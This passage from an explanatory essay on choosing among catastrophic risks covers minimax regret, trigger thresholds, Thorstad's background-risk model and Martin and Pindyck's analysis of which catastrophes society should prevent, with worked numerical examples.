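If the danger is real, the best response costs 15, so doing nothing has a regret of 85. The modest programme has the smallest maximum regret, at 7. It also has the lowest expected cost for any probability between about 2.5% and 53%, so two people who disagree widely about how likely the danger is could both support it.

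The method's weakness is that it recommends the same programme even if the danger has only a one in a million chance of being real. Anyone who can describe a bad enough disaster could get money for preventing it, much as in Pascal's mugging.

The choice can also depend on an option nobody would pick. Suppose someone proposes banning the technology, which would cost 60 if the danger isn't real and 8 if it is. The lowest possible cost in the dangerous case falls from 15 to 8, so the modest programme's largest regret rises to 14 while the full programme's stays at 10. Adding the ban to the list would therefore make the ministry switch to the full programme, even though it rejects the ban itself.

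Minimax regret is still useful for finding options that do tolerably well in very different futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) could supply the futures to compare. Its five scenarios range from slow AI progress with less disruption than expected to rapid progress with strong economic growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). If an AI policy does badly in only one of the five, officials can at least discuss how likely that one is.

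A third approach is to set *trigger thresholds*, which means agreeing in advance that a particular observation will lead to a particular action. Flood managers do this with forecasts and river levels. If evacuating a district costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm in a flood, they should evacuate once the chance of a flood passes:

1 / 20 = 5%

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) develops this kind of approach for official alerts. It uses the forecast probability of each level of severity to choose among several levels of warning. It also gives forecasters a consistent way to check how well the warnings performed, which ordinary matrices generally lack. This works well for weather because forecasters issue many warnings and soon learn which were right.

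Thresholds can help with speculative risks because people who disagree about the probability today may agree on what would change their minds. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's discussion of AI named a finding about self-copying models that would raise their probability estimate tenfold. A government could decide now what it would do if an evaluator reported that finding. Companies would then know what to expect, and nobody would have to pay for the most expensive measures before the evidence arrived.

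A threshold for action works only if the warning comes early enough. Suppose a government plans to act when an outbreak reaches 100 cases, cases double every three days, and test results take two weeks to arrive. By the time officials see the hundredth case, there are about 2,500. To act when there are actually 100 cases, they would need to set the threshold at four. A threshold can't replace advance preparation for a danger that might give no warning.

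Officials may also be tempted to move a threshold once it becomes inconvenient. They can make this harder by publishing the threshold, having an independent body decide when it has been crossed, and setting aside money for the response in advance.

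## Choosing when several catastrophes threaten at once

Ranking dangers one at a time overlooks how they affect one another. Preventing an asteroid strike fifty years from now matters less if a pandemic is likely to kill everyone before then. So someone who answers a warning by pointing to other hazards can be right that those hazards change the value of preventing this one. The size of the change depends mainly on whether the other hazards would leave survivors and whether they recur.

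### Fatal hazards in a single period

Suppose a ship has a 5% chance of a fire that would kill the whole crew on its next voyage. Fireproofing would raise the crew's chance of survival from 95% to 100%, a gain of 5 percentage points. Now add an independent 10% chance that a storm sinks the ship. Fireproofing then raises the chance of survival from 85.5% to 90%, a gain of 4.5 points. The storm removes only a tenth of the value of fireproofing, because the crew would drown anyway in only one case out of ten:

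gain in survival = chance of this hazard × chance of surviving all the others

Within a single century, then, other dangers have to be very large to make much difference to the value of eliminating the risk from AI. On Ord's estimates, if we treat the risks as independent, the combined risk from everything except AI is about 7%, which reduces that value by only about 7%.

Dealing with one fatal hazard also makes dealing with the next more worthwhile. If the fire and the storm each have a 50% chance of killing the crew, the crew's chance of survival is 25%. Removing one hazard raises it to 50%, a gain of 25 points. Removing the other then raises it to 100%, a gain of 50 points.

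The same thing happens in public health, since a child saved from measles may still die of malaria. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) argues that officials may greatly underestimate a health programme's value if they judge it only by the disease it targets. By this reasoning, the objection that something else will kill us anyway is a reason to work on the other threats as well.

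### Fatal hazards that return every century

Background risk, the danger from everything other than the hazard under discussion, matters much more if it recurs. David Thorstad explores this in *High risk, low reward*, using a model that he credits to Ord. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and each century it survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is:

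v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If humanity gets through this century, it gains *v* plus the same future again, which comes to v/r. Removing a hazard of size *a* for this century alone raises the chance of getting through by *a*, so it is worth:

a × v/r

Removing a 1% hazard is worth 0.5v when the total risk is 2% a century, but only 0.05v when the total is 20%. The hazard and the work are the same in both cases, but in the second humanity can expect a future a tenth as long.

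Unlike a cut of one percentage point, a proportional cut is worth the same whatever the total risk. Halving a total of 20% removes ten points and halving a total of 2% removes one, but each point is worth a tenth as much at 20%, so both cuts are worth 0.5*v*. Eliminating all risk for one century is worth *v*, however high the risk was. Thorstad concludes that people who argue for preventing extinction by saying the risk is very high may have been helping their opponents.

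Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its current level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. With one of their three estimates of the biological risk, the programme cost $18–50 for each year of life it saved. Thorstad's recalculation gives:

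| Total extinction risk per century | If the cut lasts for every future century | If the cut lasts for this century only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18–50 | $1,800–5,000 |
| 20% | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

For comparison, he puts the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life. This seriously weakens the claim that biosecurity is vastly better than malaria nets. But many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so some might still pay for the programme at the low end of the worst case. The biological risk is also so uncertain that the worst case in the table would run from $250 to $3.1 million across all three original estimates.

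The model gives little reason to shift attention from one extinction risk to another. Background risk reduces the value of removing any of them by the same factor, so removing a 2% hazard is still worth twice as much as removing a 1% hazard. The model does change how preventing extinction compares with other good causes, such as reducing poverty, but mostly for people who care about distant generations. Anyone who counts only people alive today can largely ignore later centuries, so the ship example is a better guide for them.

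### Whether the danger will pass

The most common reply to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay the same. If humanity is going through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards, surviving this century could be worth a great deal. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

He illustrates it with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving to enjoy a long life, and should do almost anything to improve that chance. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and might as well enjoy themselves.

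Thorstad's figures for humanity follow the same pattern. They give the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, for this century only:

| Length of the dangerous period | Risk afterwards 1% a century | 0.1% a century | 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If the risk never fell, the same cut would be worth 0.1v. So the hypothesis can raise the value more than a thousandfold, but only if the danger passes soon and the later risk is very low.

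Thorstad doubts that both will happen. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that the biggest risks come from technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can create new dangers. For example, a machine that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

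Settling other planets is another possible way to reduce the risk. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) accepts that this would protect humanity from natural disasters such as supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But natural hazards make up very little of Ord's estimate of total risk, so removing them would barely change it.

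Thorstad explicitly leaves out the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period, because he thinks the question is too big for one paper. This is a large omission, since his critics rely on that possibility. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that creating superintelligent AI may be a one-time danger, unlike nuclear war, which remains a danger as long as the weapons exist. If people survive the transition, that risk may be over, and a well-intentioned AI might protect them from other hazards. The essay gives a 5 or 10% chance that something, whether AI or space settlement, will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why it should be 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was a personal judgement.

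Even 5% makes a big difference. Suppose the risk is 20% this century. There is a 95% chance that it stays at 20%, so that surviving this century is worth 5v, and a 5% chance that it falls to 0.1% from the next century on, so that surviving is worth about 1,000v. The average is:

(0.95 × 5v) + (0.05 × 1,000v) ≈ 55v

Removing a 1% hazard this century is then worth about 0.55v, eleven times as much as when the risk was certain to stay at 20%. Nearly all of that value comes from the 5% chance that the risk falls. If that chance were 0.5%, removing the hazard would be worth only about 0.1v.

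The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, goes much further. He supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill us before we reached it. Together these make preventing extinction a hundredth as valuable as it would be if survival were guaranteed. He thinks this reduction is trivial when the future might contain 10⁵² people.

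This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Thorstad has shown that the value must be small, but it depends on an enormous number that almost no evidence supports, rather like Pascal's mugging. One commenter objected that large promised payoffs usually become less likely as they grow. Another pointed out that the case for preventing extinction used to require only a dangerous technology and a large future, but now also requires a way to make nearly all risk disappear, which many funders may not believe in.

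The effects of prevention might also last beyond one century. Permanently removing a 1% hazard would gain 50v if the total risk was 2%, and about 0.26v if it was 20%. Both gains are larger than for one century, but the ratio between them grows from 10 to 190 because other hazards have many more chances to wipe out the benefit. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could hold down risks millions of years from now. But a vaccine platform or a treaty might plausibly last a century or two, which would still be worth more than his one-century figures suggest.

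### Catastrophes that leave people poorer

When a disaster leaves survivors, as most do, background risk can have the opposite effect. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, studied disasters that reduce *consumption*, meaning everything people buy and use. Their simplest example has two periods, now and later. Consumption would be 1 in each, but two catastrophes are certain to happen before the second period unless society pays to prevent them, and each would halve consumption.

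Extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, so they measure welfare as:

−(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later)

Welfare values here are negative, and closer to zero is better. If there were only one catastrophe and society did not prevent it, welfare would be −(1/1 + 1/0.5), or −3. If society instead gave up a third of its consumption in both periods to prevent the catastrophe, welfare would be −(1/0.667 + 1/0.667), which is also −3, so the most it would pay is 33% of consumption.

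If society faced both catastrophes, it would pay up to 40% to prevent one of them. It would pay up to 60% to prevent both, which is less than double because each sacrifice makes the next one hurt more.

Now suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Taken separately, each is worth 40% and seems a good buy. But the results are:

| What society prevents | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
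|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society should prevent one catastrophe and accept the other. Once it has prevented the first, only the second remains, and preventing it is worth only 33% but still costs 35%. Here "we are already dealing with something else" is a sound reason to leave a danger alone, even one just as bad as the danger society is dealing with.

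### Why "worst first" can fail

Dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then deciding about the rest is not always the best policy. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes, in a version of the model where disasters strike at random and can recur. Society would pay up to 50% of its consumption to prevent the worst, and preventing it would cost a third. It would pay up to 37.5% to prevent each of the other two, at a cost of 20% each.

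To compare the options, they turn each percentage into a benefit or a cost in welfare terms. With the same attitude to consumption as before, a willingness to pay *w* becomes a benefit B = 1/(1 − w) − 1, and a price *t* becomes a cost K = 1/(1 − t) − 1. The best set of catastrophes to prevent is the one with the highest score:

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

For the two smaller catastrophes, B is 0.6 and K is 0.25, so preventing both scores (1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/(1.25 × 1.25), or 1.41. That makes society as well off as if its consumption had risen by 41% for ever with no prevention at all. The options compare as follows:

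| What society prevents | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| The worst only | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The worst and one smaller one | 1.39 |
| The two smaller ones | 1.41 |

If society could prevent only one catastrophe, it should choose the worst. But the best combination of catastrophes to prevent may not include that one, and a society that had started with it would then have to reverse its decision to get the best result. The only completely reliable method is to check every combination, and with 20 catastrophes there are more than a million.

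The effect is small when prevention is cheap. If society would pay 10% of consumption to avoid a disaster and prevention costs 0.01%, no realistic combination of other projects will make prevention not worthwhile. The ordinary rule of doing whatever is worth more than it costs also works well for a single project such as a dam, but it can fail for a large number of small projects. If there are many catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should prevent only about 17 of them.

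### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck applied their method to seven real dangers. The answer depends on *risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. They tried a value of 2, as in the examples above, and a value of 4, which gives much more weight to very severe losses. All percentages are shares of consumption, paid every year for ever.

| Catastrophe | Cost of preventing it | Worth (risk aversion 2) | Prevent it? | Worth (risk aversion 4) | Prevent it? |
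|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Preventing any one of the seven catastrophes would be worth more than it costs, but society should not prevent them all, whether risk aversion is lower or higher. With higher risk aversion, society should prevent a climate catastrophe instead of bioterrorism, because rare, severe losses matter much more. In these estimates, a climate catastrophe has a 0.4% chance of happening each year and would cut consumption by about 20%, while a bioterrorist attack is ten times as likely but would cut it by only 3%.

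This table isn't reliable enough to set a budget. Martin and Pindyck call the numbers rough, and some are little better than guesses. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged one estimate of about a 50% chance in ten years with others of around 5%. The 2% cost of preventing a pandemic is their best guess. They also left out nuclear war and asteroids. But the table shows that two people can agree on every probability and cost and still disagree about which danger to accept, because they weigh severe losses differently.

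### Why the two models disagree

Background risk raises the value of preventing a catastrophe in Martin and Pindyck's model because other catastrophes would leave people poorer, and poorer people benefit more from avoiding a further loss. It lowers that value in Thorstad's model because another catastrophe could wipe out the people who would have benefited.

In Martin and Pindyck's model, other disasters leave people alive but poorer. If a catastrophe cuts consumption from 1 to 0.5, welfare in that period falls from −1 to −2, a loss of 1. If another disaster has already halved consumption, the same catastrophe cuts it from 0.5 to 0.25, and welfare falls from −2 to −4, a loss of 2, even though consumption falls by only half as much. In Thorstad's model, preventing one catastrophe achieves nothing if another occurs, because nobody is left to benefit.

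When someone names a rival danger, it therefore helps to ask what that danger would do. If it would make people poor, it may be a reason to spend more on preventing the first danger, at least until someone deals with the rival, whereas if it would kill everyone, it is a reason to spend less, though perhaps only slightly.

Many disasters fall between the two. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 4–5% of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on what the survivors consumed. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, found that society should be willing to give up more than 10% of its consumption to prevent such pandemics, and that a good part of that figure came from the background threat of economic disasters. This result is less secure than the one about consumption alone, because it relies on converting each death into an equivalent loss of consumption.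 Someone who measured deaths directly might not find that a risk of recession made those deaths worse.

### When to spread effort

Diminishing returns are the simplest reason to work on several risks at once. Martin and Pindyck show that if each further step towards preventing a catastrophe costs about as much as the last, society should prevent each catastrophe either completely or not at all, with at most one partly prevented. But if the first steps are almost free and the last ones are prohibitively expensive, it should do something about all of them.

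When hazards are fatal, there is a further reason to work on the largest first. Suppose one has a 50% chance of killing everyone and another 20%, and a million dollars removes one percentage point from either. Removing a point from the larger hazard raises the chance of survival by 0.8 points, because there is an 80% chance of surviving the other. Removing a point from the smaller one raises it by only 0.5. So we should work on the larger hazard until the two are equal, then divide the money between them. For risks of 1% and 2%, the two gains are almost the same. Dow, Philipson and colleagues, in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, argue that people look after their health in a similar way, because preventing one cause of death is worth more to someone who is likely to survive the others.

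Uncertainty about which danger is real can also be a reason to spread money across several, but only if returns diminish. Suppose 100 donors are choosing between two dangers, only one of which is real. The first half of their combined money would save 40 million lives if spent on the real danger, and the second half would save another 10 million. Each donor has a 60% chance of picking the real one.

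| How the donors choose | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| All follow the same person's judgement | 30 million |
| Split the money equally | 40 million |
| Each follows their own independent judgement | about 42 million |
| Each judges independently, then all follow the majority | about 49 million |

The last method does best because the majority of 100 independent judges would be right about 98% of the time. But if the donors share their errors, the majority could be no more reliable than one person, and following it would be the worst option in the table. Donors who suspect this should probably split the money.

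As with emergency food, one measure that reduces several risks can be better than a separate measure for each. In the table of seven catastrophes, preventing nuclear terrorism and preventing bioterrorism each cost 3%. If the same surveillance and intelligence work prevented both for a total of 3%, society should pay for it at either level of risk aversion, even though preventing bioterrorism alone fails the test at the higher level.

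### Who is choosing

One researcher changes the total effort so little that she can treat everyone else's as fixed. She should work on the danger where her next few years would achieve the most. She doesn't need to divide her time among several dangers to keep a balance, because society can spread its effort across them even if each person specializes.

People's decisions about their own safety are a poor guide to what society should do. *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001) shows that, under reasonable assumptions, a person who faces other large risks of death or financial loss will pay less to reduce a given risk of dying. Small background risks have a negligible effect. A soldier at war may sensibly skip sunscreen, but a health ministry would be wrong to conclude that skin cancer will matter less in that country after the war.

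A large funder can use up the best opportunities in a small field, so it has to consider what other funders will do. Suppose two foundations notice the same neglected danger, which has good uses for only $20 million. If each gives $20 million without telling the other, half of the money will go to less useful work. Telling one of them to work on another danger may then be good advice, even if both were right about the first.

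A government's choices are large enough to change the background risk. In Thorstad's model, with a total risk of 20% a century, permanently removing a hazard that contributes 1 percentage point is worth about 0.26v. Ten separate studies, each of one such hazard, would therefore give a combined value of about 2.6v. Removing all ten would cut the total risk to 10% and be worth 5v, nearly twice as much. A minister who rejects each proposal because the other nine dangers would remain could reject all ten, although the government could have dealt with them together.
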